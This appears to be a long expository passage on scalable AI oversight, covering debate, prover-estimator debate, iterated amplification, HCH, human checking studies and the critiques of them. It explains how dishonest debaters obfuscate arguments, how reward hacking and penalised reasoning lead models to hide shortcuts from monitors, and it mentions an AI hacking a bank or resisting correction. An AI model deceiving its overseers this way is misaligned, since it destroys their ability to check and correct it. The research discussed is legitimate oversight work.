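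Differences between models may also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. Much of that relationship, but not all, disappeared after accounting for the gap in accuracy between the models. They caution that they have shown only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

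If someone notices the shared assumption, testing it is sometimes better than collecting more judgements that depend on it. In the honesty example, an overseer who confirmed that the model can't recognise tests could lower their estimate of the chance that it is dishonest after two passes from 17% to about 1%. An overseer who found that it can recognise them would know to ignore both results.

Bowkis and colleagues point to the Bayesian belief network, a technique from safety engineering that diagrams how claims depend on one another, with probabilities attached. It would give the right answer in the honesty example, but only if someone had included the assumption in the diagram.

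Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI system replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture most of what it showed. A separate system would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how much of the original research they captured. Human reviewers would then have fewer results to combine. Asking an AI system to pick out the most important papers would also shorten the list, but the reviewers would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether AI systems can forecast events that depend on one another, and whether new procedures help non-experts combine correlated evidence in cases where an expert knows the answer. They present all of these as future research, with no results yet.

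## Can a checker judge work it could not have done?

An overseer who can't rely on workers agreeing with one another has to judge the work itself. In a chapter on verification and price, Babbage argued that buyers pay the seller's price plus the cost of checking that the goods are as good as promised.

Babbage's simplest cases came from the grocer's shop. Anyone could see at a glance whether loaf sugar was good, so every shop charged much the same for it and made very little profit on it. Tea was extremely hard to judge, and a dishonest seller could mix it well enough to fool a practised eye. Its price varied widely, and grocers were keener to sell it than anything else.

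Sometimes checking cost so much that it was cheaper to make goods than to buy them. The British government could usually buy goods for less than it would cost to make them, but it built its own flour mills at Deptford because buying flour would have meant checking every sack and paying people to keep up with new ways of adulterating it.

### When is checking easier than doing?

Checking often takes much less skill than doing the work, as when someone spots a crooked pin or Lean checks a proof. Babbage noticed that the ease of checking affects where people can work. Needle-makers sent some stages of the job out to workers' cottages, and he thought this was possible only with a "sure and quick method" of knowing that the work was good and that the worker had used all the materials.

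"Single-press" lace looked as good as "double-press" lace, but its threads slipped in the wash and nearly ruined it. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee, not one person in a thousand could tell the two apart, and even lace-makers needed a magnifying glass. So being able to do a job doesn't guarantee being able to check it by eye.

Clover seed is a more hopeful case because growing a sample could expose bad seed. Dealers "doctored" old white clover seed by wetting it and drying it in sulphur fumes, and improved the colour of red clover seed with indigo. The result looked like the best fresh seed, and neither country shopkeepers nor farmers could tell the difference. But when a witness tried some doctored seed, barely one grain in a hundred grew, compared with 80 or 90 in a hundred for good seed.

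On those figures, a farmer could plant ten seeds from a sack and reject the sack if fewer than four came up. Good seed would fail less than once in a thousand tests, and fully doctored seed would almost never pass. The farmer would need some time before the sowing season, but no knowledge of sulphur or indigo.

Testing a sample of the seed works because the test measures what the seed does instead of how it looks, and because a doctored sack is bad throughout. Many kinds of work are not like this. If only one of the clinic's 400 pieces of code is harmful, an engineer who reads forty at random has a one in ten chance of seeing it.

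### Splitting until every part can be checked

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) turns the needle-makers' practice into a rule for AI systems that hand work to one another. Under this rule, called "contract-first decomposition", a system should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective or complex to verify, or verifying it would take too many resources, the system should keep splitting the task until each part suits an available check, such as a formal proof or an automatic test.

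This is good advice where it applies. An AI agent building a website can split off the payment form, and then the part of the form that adds up the bill, which a test can check against known totals. Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that negotiating and verifying add overhead, so they recommend that the delegator skip the procedure and just do the work when a task is short, low-risk and predictable.

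The rule assumes that enough splitting will produce parts that somebody can check. That assumption may fail when the quality being judged belongs to the whole. Tomašev and colleagues mention designing a compelling logo as a highly subjective task, which typically needs repeated human feedback. An overseer could check that the logo uses two colours and fits on a business card, but a dull logo could pass both tests. In the clinic's program, a reader can verify every entry on the sheets for pieces 112 and 305 without noticing that the two pieces together leak patients' names.

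When splitting fails, the overseer might look for a worker who can be trusted without a check. Babbage's farmers did this when they paid extra to seed dealers who had the skill to recognise doctored seed and the integrity not to sell it. The overseer could also do the work directly, as the government did when it milled its own flour. But the government knew how to mill flour, whereas a weak overseer can't do the job and so has to trust somebody or turn the work down.

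### Wrong somewhere, but nobody knows where

Splitting can also fail when a checker could easily verify any one part, because there may be far too many to check. Debate between two AI models is supposed to solve this. One debater splits its argument into parts, the other picks the part it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge, so the judge doesn't have to check the whole argument.

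Debate works only if the honest debater can find the mistake in the dishonest debater's argument. In *Debate update*, the AI safety researchers Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can prevent this with an *obfuscated argument*. Such an argument is wrong because of a few faulty steps among a great many, and neither debater knows which ones.

A checker can quickly show that 8,051 is not prime without finding its factors. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime.

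Alice nevertheless argues that 8,051 is prime, and splits her case into three claims:

- No number from 2 to 30 divides it.
- No number from 31 to 60 divides it.
- No number from 61 to 89 divides it.

The split is valid. If all three claims were true, 8,051 would be prime, because the smaller of two factors can't be more than 89. Bob knows that exactly one claim is false, but not which. If he picks a range, Alice will split it into smaller ranges, and they will repeat this until he picks a single number. If Bob guesses each time, he has about a one in 88 chance of ending up at 83, which does divide 8,051. Otherwise the judge will check some other number, find that Alice is right about it, and decide in her favour.

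Bob could try all 88 numbers. But Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, which has 617 digits. A computer can quickly show that it has factors, but searching for them this way would take longer than the age of the universe.

Worse, a dishonest debater can make Bob's complaint about a sound argument. Alice could respond to a long, correct proof by saying that it must contain a mistake but that she can't find it. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument and one debater who doubts it, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

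Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would defeat debate, since Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. They were more worried by debates between people on physics questions about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

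In their method, a debater starts with an answer to defend, which may be false. The debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should be one an honest person might make and strong enough to support the answer. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater either reaches something true, which is easy to defend, or collects so many false but plausible assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

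Honest arguments about the same questions were only a little tidier. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. On the small claims at the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to expect. They give examples rather than a count, so their work doesn't show how common the problem would be on other subjects.

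They conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or if it still holds with a few flaws. They expect the same limit to apply to iterated amplification. The limit doesn't apply to proofs in Lean because a program checks every step, whereas a human judge can't read millions of steps.

### Asking for odds instead of the mistake

In an ordinary debate, Bob loses if he can't point to the false claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which he only has to give sensible odds. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*, and each round goes like this:

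1. Alice says whether Bob's current probability for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Those probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the one Bob gave earlier, Alice wins points in proportion to the gap, provided she named the right direction. If she named the wrong direction, she loses points.
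4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the points depend on how far Bob's probability was from that verdict. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer to the main question agrees with Bob's estimate. Bob loses whatever she wins.

In the debate about 8,051, Bob says that exactly one of Alice's three claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a two-thirds chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks the range from 31 to 60, says that two-thirds is too low, and the judge checks the whole range. From Alice's point of view, there is a two-thirds chance that she is right and gains 1/3 of a point, and a one-third chance that she is wrong and loses 2/3. Her average gain is

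(2/3 × 1/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 0.

She would do no better by saying the estimate is too high. To profit, she would need to know which claim is false, and she doesn't.

Bob has to give odds for combinations of claims because his estimates must be consistent. If he treated the three claims as independent, his figures would imply a 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 chance, or about 30%, that 8,051 is prime. He had already put that chance at zero, so Alice could have won points from the contradiction.

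Alice does better if she is honest. If Bob lies about the main claim, either his later estimates or the judge's verdict must eventually contradict the lie. The points available grow in each round, so Alice wins back more than she has lost.

### What the guarantee depends on

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from profiting, using computing power comparable to hers. Their proof that an honest Alice can win requires a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

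Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be mistaken for the claim to fail, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Alice's argument about 8,051 has a ρ of 3, because one false claim out of three would make it fail. An argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 1,000.

Large values of ρ make the method useless in practice. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the splitting. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 of a point. With a ρ of 1,000, the reward is far too small to use for training.

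In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But they don't know how often such evidence exists, or whether a human judge could tell if it is independent. People often misjudge independence, as the 27 programs for the missile problem showed.

An honest prover whose only argument is unstable will lose, even if the argument is correct. This is the safer kind of error, but Barnes pointed out in a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving that it leaves her original problem unsolved. An overseer could always avoid accepting bad arguments by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to accept the good ones. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem.

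The proof also requires the prover to know the right answer to every subclaim, and the number of subclaims has to be small because Bob's workload includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Irving said in the same discussion that if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she could make arguments that Bob can't handle. So the estimator is not a weak overseer, and the only weak participant is the human at the end, who judges a single small claim. Irving accepted that systematic human biases could break the method at that step too.

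The original version of the paper, which is about the difficulty of finding flaws in long arguments, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

So far the practical evidence is discouraging but thin. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator, starting with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. The models debated questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Training did not produce truthful reasoning. Provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates settled into exchanges that revealed nothing.

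Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, and argue that the models' small size was not the only cause. That is hard to establish with models this weak. Before training, their estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. They also trained it to match the judge's verdicts instead of using the points in the original rules. The experiment shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee successful training, but it is weak evidence of what far stronger models would do.

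### How well do people check a model's answers?

All these schemes rely on a person judging the last small claim correctly. Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge a model's answers when they know it is usually but not always right. The questions each had two possible answers and came from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most people had little knowledge to draw on.

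In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had got three of the four right. The discussions raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have got 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Half the participants first read arguments for both sides. This group did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but showed no clear improvement overall.

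The second study gave people a much better chance of succeeding. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 a question, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation, the list might suggest looking up each important word.

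| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and its list of questions | about half of 106 | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer only | about half of 106 | 74% |
| No AI help | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone | – | 75% |

The 106 people did roughly 1,700 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. The lists of questions didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful.

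Worse, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suspect that finding support for any statement in the answer made people more confident in its conclusion. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so checking them one by one may be misleading. Later participants received a bonus of $15 for each correct answer, but this did not fix the problem.

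The two best performers in the group without AI help scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. That group had only ten people, and two others in it scored 50% and 58%, so the high scores may be luck. But they suggest that a careful person with a search engine could answer the questions.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* found in 2022 that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They think much of the gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know.

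These studies used simple procedures and models from 2023, so they don't show that human checking is hopeless. They do suggest that letting checkers form their own view before they see the model's answer is an easy precaution. The clinic's second reader already works this way, without seeing the first reader's sheet.

### Specialists who can only say no

A checker who can't confirm that one answer is right may still know that another is wrong. For example, a heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements.

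Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the overseer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field. Usually the specialist says no, which rules out one option. The overseer then counts how often the model avoids the ruled-out options.

A model that gives the right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A model that gives a wrong answer still avoids it with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

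*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

The table shows how well this worked on four standard tests. The ± figures are standard deviations, which indicate how much an estimate from one sample would typically vary.

| Test | Accuracy on the full test | Estimate from correct answers | Estimate from ruled-out options | Questions in each sample |
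|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 300 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 300 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 300 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 120 |

The estimates from ruled-out options are about right on average but much less precise. To match the precision of 100 correct answers, an overseer needs 100 × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) ruled-out options, where *K* is the number of options per question and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is about 386 for a model with 70% accuracy on questions with four options, and 7,100 for a model with 20% accuracy on questions with 16. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a model on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries.

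They also used the estimates to choose between ways of organising AI agents, and the chosen designs beat several devised by hand. Encouragingly, a checker's "no" may therefore be enough to improve a system as well as measure it.

But Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists in these experiments by generating the ruled-out options from answer keys, so the specialists never made a mistake. Suppose real specialists fail to recognise one in ten cases in their own field. With four options, a model whose true accuracy is 70% will then appear to be about 64% accurate. An overseer without an answer key could not easily notice this.

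The method also measures how often a model is right, not whether a particular answer is right. If the overseer asks every specialist about one patient and all but one say no, the remaining option must be correct, provided nobody has made a mistake and the list of options is complete. For a new kind of problem, it may be hard to know what belongs on that list.

### Workers who learn to pass the check

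A check that works may stop working once it affects what workers earn. Babbage describes several trades in which sellers adapted to what buyers could see. When buyers learned to recognise clover seed coloured with indigo, dealers switched to logwood, another dye. Hosiers wetted cheap stockings and stretched them on frames to shape the calf, but the stockings lost this shape in the first wash. Some watchmakers fitted a hand that seemed to show the seconds but had no proper mechanism behind it.

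In his best example, a British expedition to the Niger took many needles guaranteed "not to cut in the eye", meaning that the eye would not cut the thread. Customers returned them because they had no eyes, though the guarantee was technically true.

AI training can produce the same result without anybody intending to cheat, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits loopholes in its scoring and so defeats its designers' purpose. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts, such as looking up a test's answers instead of working them out, and mentions 90 of them in the reasoning it writes before answering. Its developer then penalises every mention, and the model still takes 100 shortcuts but mentions only 30. An overseer who counts mentions will think the problem has shrunk by two-thirds, even though the number of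 hidden shortcuts has risen from 10 to 70.

Like the buyers who rejected indigo, this developer would act on a visible sign of the problem and encourage a less visible version of it. Babbage's remedies relied on reputation. He wanted workers' names on their work where possible, so that they would get the credit or blame. He also thought merchants could check a large manufacturer's goods less, because it would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from one bad sale. A cottage weaver caught by one buyer could hope that the others wouldn't hear of it, so buyers had to inspect every piece of calico, even though most weavers were honest.

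An AI developer can easily record which model did what. Catching a model taking a shortcut in training damages its reputation, but the penalty also changes how the model behaves next time. The model may stop taking shortcuts, or it may only stop mentioning them. A developer who wants overseers to keep checking the model's reasoning for signs of trouble therefore has a reason not to penalise what it writes there. Even then, the overseers will miss any shortcut the model doesn't mention.

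## Who divides the task if nobody involved could do the whole?

An overseer who can judge only small pieces of work needs somebody to choose the pieces. In the historical cases, that person already understood the job. The pin workshops copied a craft whose guild masters had made whole pins, and Prony's mathematicians already knew how to calculate logarithms when they hired people to do the addition. Even in the million-move experiment, the researchers wrote the puzzle's solution into every prompt.

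The hardest oversight problems may have no planner who could do the whole task. If nobody understands a task well enough to do it, nobody can be very sure that a list of subtasks covers it. This *planner gap* is less serious if people can sensibly split problems they can't solve.

People who couldn't do a whole task can sometimes still divide it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. Someone who couldn't do the whole job might still divide it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. OpenAI assumes that people can divide any piece of a task into clear smaller parts, and that they can do the smallest parts themselves, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If so, nobody has to plan the whole job, because each person plans only the next level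 down.

### Splitting one level at a time

Iterated amplification turns this idea into a way of training a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it for tasks that no single person could do or judge. Training starts with a person and a model that answers at random. Four processes then run side by side:

1. The person takes a question and asks a smaller one that would help. A copy of the model answers it. After a fixed number of these subquestions, the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
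2. A second model studies records of these sessions and learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining answers.
3. The imitator, working with copies of the main model, answers many more questions in the same way.
4. The main model learns to give those final answers directly, without splitting anything.

A person with several copies of the model should do slightly better than one copy alone. As the model learns to match this team, its copies become more useful, so the team improves and gives the model something better to imitate.

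Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. Here is part of their plan, two levels deep:

- Which design would be more useful?
  - Which routes and groups of passengers would each serve well or badly?
  - How many people could each carry, and how many would use it?
  - How fast and reliable would each be?
- Which would cost more?
  - What would each cost to build?
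  - What would each cost to maintain?
  - What harm would each do to the landscape and to life in the city?
  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- What could go wrong with each?

Early in training, the copies' answers to all of these are useless. But the person can answer some much smaller questions without help, such as what a similar line cost elsewhere, and the model learns to answer those. The person can then use the model's answers to estimate building costs, and the model learns to do that too. Eventually the model can compare total costs in one step, and the person at the top only has to weigh cost against usefulness and risk, without needing to know how engineers price a tunnel.

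Weighing the answers takes value judgements as well as facts. There is no outside score for how much extra delay is worth a billion pounds, so the model has to learn the city's values from how the person combines the answers.

The finished model answers the whole question at once, without keeping the plan, and may reach its answer by a different route. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. The drawback is that an overseer has no record of intermediate steps to inspect afterwards.

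### Five tasks with the splits supplied

The 2018 experiments tested whether this kind of training works when good splits are available. Christiano and colleagues used five small computing tasks and wrote a program to take the person's place:

| Task | How the program split a question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after many identical shuffles | Ask about half the shuffles, then about the other half from there | 7,000 |
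| Find the value of a variable defined by two others | Find both values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over every input that fits a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first stop on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Find the label belonging to a group of connected points | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

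To find where card 5 goes after 40 shuffles, for example, the program uses a copy of the model to find where it goes after 20. If the answer is position 31, the program then uses a copy to find where a card in position 31 goes after 20 more. The model learned to answer questions about 20 shuffles from questions about 10.

The model learned all five tasks nearly as fast as one trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while this method used the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. This is good evidence that a model can learn a hard task from somebody who supplies only the splits.

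The experiments by Christiano and colleagues don't show who could divide a task that nobody involved could do whole. The designers knew how to solve every task and, as OpenAI put it, pretended that they didn't. They also supplied correct answers to the simplest questions and chose training questions that covered every subquestion the program would ask. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

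### Hugh and his copies

The argument for harder tasks relies on a thought experiment in which Hugh has an hour to answer a question and can consult a machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had an hour and the same machine. Each question he types therefore goes, in effect, to another Hugh, who can consult further Hughs. Christiano calls this arrangement *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". If every Hugh asks ten questions, the ninth level below the top has a billion Hughs.

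Hugh comes from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's ideas that Christiano had no major disagreements with. HCH is an ideal that iterated amplification is meant to approximate, and nobody builds the tree at any point in training. In a stronger version of HCH, the people in the tree can also talk to one another directly and keep shared notes.

In HCH, a Hugh who doesn't know how to split a problem can ask other Hughs, which is one reply to the planner gap. Christiano and colleagues likewise expect that a capable enough model could help find useful subquestions. The FAQ suggests approaching a hard mathematical problem by listing possible lines of attack and then trying each. One Hugh might find these by looking at a feature of the problem and asking whether he has solved anything similar. This reasonably describes what mathematicians do, but spotting the similarity may be the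 hard part, and it's not obvious how to split that step.

### Is there a threshold?

Christiano's hope depends on what he calls *universality*, the idea that a group above some threshold of ability can reach any answer given enough time and copies, while a group below it stays stuck no matter how large it grows. According to the FAQ, Christiano thinks chimpanzees are below the threshold and most humans past a certain level of intelligence are above it.

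The FAQ defends this with a hypothetical calculation. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. A billion copies of that person could do that much thinking in two years if they could share it out perfectly.

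This arithmetic assumes the point at issue, that less able people are slower but can eventually take every step. It also treats one long life as equivalent to many short ones. A person who thought for two billion years would remember what they had learned, whereas each new Hugh has to learn it from somebody else's notes within the hour.

Almost anyone is also universal in a trivial sense. With enough paper, Prony's computers could have carried out any modern program by hand, one instruction at a time. But somebody would have had to give them the program, and they wouldn't have understood what it was doing.

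Christiano later tried to specify what else an overseer needs. *Towards formalizing universality* describes a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If the supervised model were one of those simpler computations, it would have no relevant knowledge that its overseer lacked. Christiano writes that both amplification and debate seem to depend on whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but humans fundamentally can't understand it.

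Christiano and colleagues require only a small gain from each round of training. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn. But the rounds produce a large improvement only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. If every round makes the model 10% more capable, a hundred rounds will make it nearly 14,000 times more capable, on whatever scale one is using. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total will never reach 22%. Splitting helps in every round in both cases, so we can't tell from a few successful rounds which case applies.

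### Safer workers who know less

Some schemes limit how much each worker sees, for safety. If somebody finds an argument clever enough to turn a well-meaning worker against the project, consulting ten copies of that worker gives no protection, because the argument will persuade all ten. Christiano suggested cutting every question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument.

He measured simplicity by how likely a question is to come up when a person invents questions at random. He thought it would be feasible to test 100 million random questions on a careful overseer, and felt fairly safe in assuming that none of them would be an attack. He felt unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions, and wasn't sure where between the two numbers attacks would start to appear. If workers see only questions from the safe range, an attack on the group has to still work after being split into those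 questions.

But splitting a question can also remove context that a worker needs to answer it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gave translation as an example. People who have learned French from thousands of sentences can often translate a new one without being able to explain how, and they can use that knowledge only by reading the whole sentence. The French word *avocat*, for instance, means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The sentence usually makes clear which is meant, but a worker who sees only the word has to guess.

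Christiano accepted this and proposed to keep splitting anyway. Translations would get worse, and after enough splitting the group might not know any French, only how to consult a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable as long as the group remained universal, because it could then relearn what it had lost from books and people.

Dai replied that the loss might include the qualities that made the workers safe. To help somebody properly, a worker has to notice when a request is ambiguous, guess what the person would object to, and leave that person in control. People do much of this without knowing how they do it, as is also true of translation. Workers who saw only fragments would be too literal and often wouldn't realise they had misunderstood. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks a bank, not knowing that its user would think this wrong.

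Christiano called the bank example an easily avoided failure of competence. He was more concerned that a system might try to stop people from correcting it, and hoped that a less able system could still avoid doing so. Dai was also sceptical about relearning from outside sources, because large chunks of outside material could carry the same dangerous arguments and small chunks would leave out the same knowledge. If the group had to learn nearly everything that way, Dai was unsure what splitting the task had contributed.

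The disagreement is partly about how much a fragment has to contain. Limiting each fragment to one word ruins a translation. A limit of one page probably does little harm, but a page has plenty of room for a clever argument. Nobody has shown that any size is both small enough to be safe and large enough to be useful.

### Can a group understand what none of its members do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader objection in 2018 using a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The room as a whole might be said to understand Chinese, but the man can't use that understanding to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky argued that a group of decent people could likewise carry out a plan that none of them understood, and that their decency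 would have no effect on the plan.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine workers who live for one day, start with arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He then asked how a long series of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, one that depends on calculus and has no everyday analogy. If some worker comes to understand the method, the one-day limit can't be as tight as it sounds. If none does, the workers are running a program they don't understand, and Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Nobody can then tell whether the program is doing good or harm.

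The FAQ considers a similar case, in which people who know no calculus have to build a rocket. It answers that they could store what the group learns in shared notes and act like ants in a colony. But Yudkowsky's complaint is that an ant can't steer the colony, and the FAQ expresses uncertainty about how the details would work.

Christiano replied that a system becomes dangerous when something in it searches hard for results that nobody intended. He wasn't claiming that good parts always make a good whole, but he hoped to combine weak, safe workers in ways that improved their ability without setting off such a search. He agreed that well-meaning workers could start one by accident, and that amplification would then have failed.

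Yudkowsky also doubted that a model could imitate people accurately enough. Amplification copies a team, builds a new team from the copies, and copies that, so mistakes can accumulate. If a model is right 99% of the time and its team needs two correct answers, the team will be right about 98% of the time. After six levels with nothing to correct the errors, it will be right about 53% of the time. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy on the shallowest questions quickly approached 100%, which presumably limited the accumulation of errors.

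Worse, an imitation that fools a human judge could still differ from a person in ways no human can detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. He wanted imperfect copies to be merely less competent, and to catch dangerous behaviour he relied on additional methods, such as letting a smarter overseer inspect the model's workings. He said developing those methods was a hard problem in its own right.

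DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, shows that repeated self-improvement can produce very large gains in skill. It improved by searching ahead and then learning to predict what the search would find, which is much like amplification. But the rules of Go determine who has won. Yudkowsky argued that without such a score, a system can improve only as far as its own judgement would take it if it thought for longer. Christiano agreed, but thought even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

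### Are organisations a fair comparison?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, attacked the idea from another direction in 2022. He thought that anybody who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know how badly humans split up mental work. In his view, the scarce skill is choosing subproblems that fit together, so a scheme that leaves this to ordinary people has skipped the difficult part. (He described his post as a deliberately one-sided rant, harsher than his considered opinion, and also cited Ought's experiment in passing problems from person to person.)

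Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and a lawyer knows contract law. He expected the two of them to produce a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contracts. People have had centuries and plenty of money to solve this problem and still haven't found a good general solution.

An engineer who commented on the post explained why this happens. Ten people designing a device together had to keep explaining things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with the laser might be a different algorithm. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely.

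Christiano and colleagues had already answered some of this. They argued that copies of a model don't have careers to protect and can work one after another on a job that people couldn't do in parallel. They also argued that organisations often achieve far more than individuals despite their waste, and another commenter made the same point about successful companies. Wentworth didn't dispute this, but he asked whether a group could succeed when no member did a large part of the thinking, which companies hardly ever attempt.

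Dai was sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth was too confident, because economists' theories of why organisations are inefficient mostly assume that people want different things, and copies of one helpful person wouldn't. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

I think the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the best reply to Wentworth's examples. A firm has to teach its procedures to each new employee, while a developer can train one model and copy it. A small office couldn't spend 10,000 hours perfecting a method of working together, but spread over a billion copies of a model, that time would be negligible. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if the hope depended on it, people should be testing it. Shah also pointed out that a hundred rounds in which each agent asks two subquestions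 would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents. Wentworth saw no reason to expect that to help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

He also worried about what would spread through such a large group. Suppose one worker in a million ignores the question and writes something false but gripping, such as an urgent warning for whoever is at the top. A tree of a billion workers will contain about a thousand of these messages. People at each level pass on whatever seems most important, so even if everyone involved is honest and doing their best, the messages that reach the top will be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true.

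### Letting the model draw up the plan

If people are bad at choosing subproblems, a capable model could choose them instead. Shi and colleagues tried this on their safety-related questions. A Gemini model divided each task and answered every subtask several times. Where its answers agreed, it filled in a suggestion that the person could edit. The person worked on the remaining subtasks, and the model either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers for the person to review.

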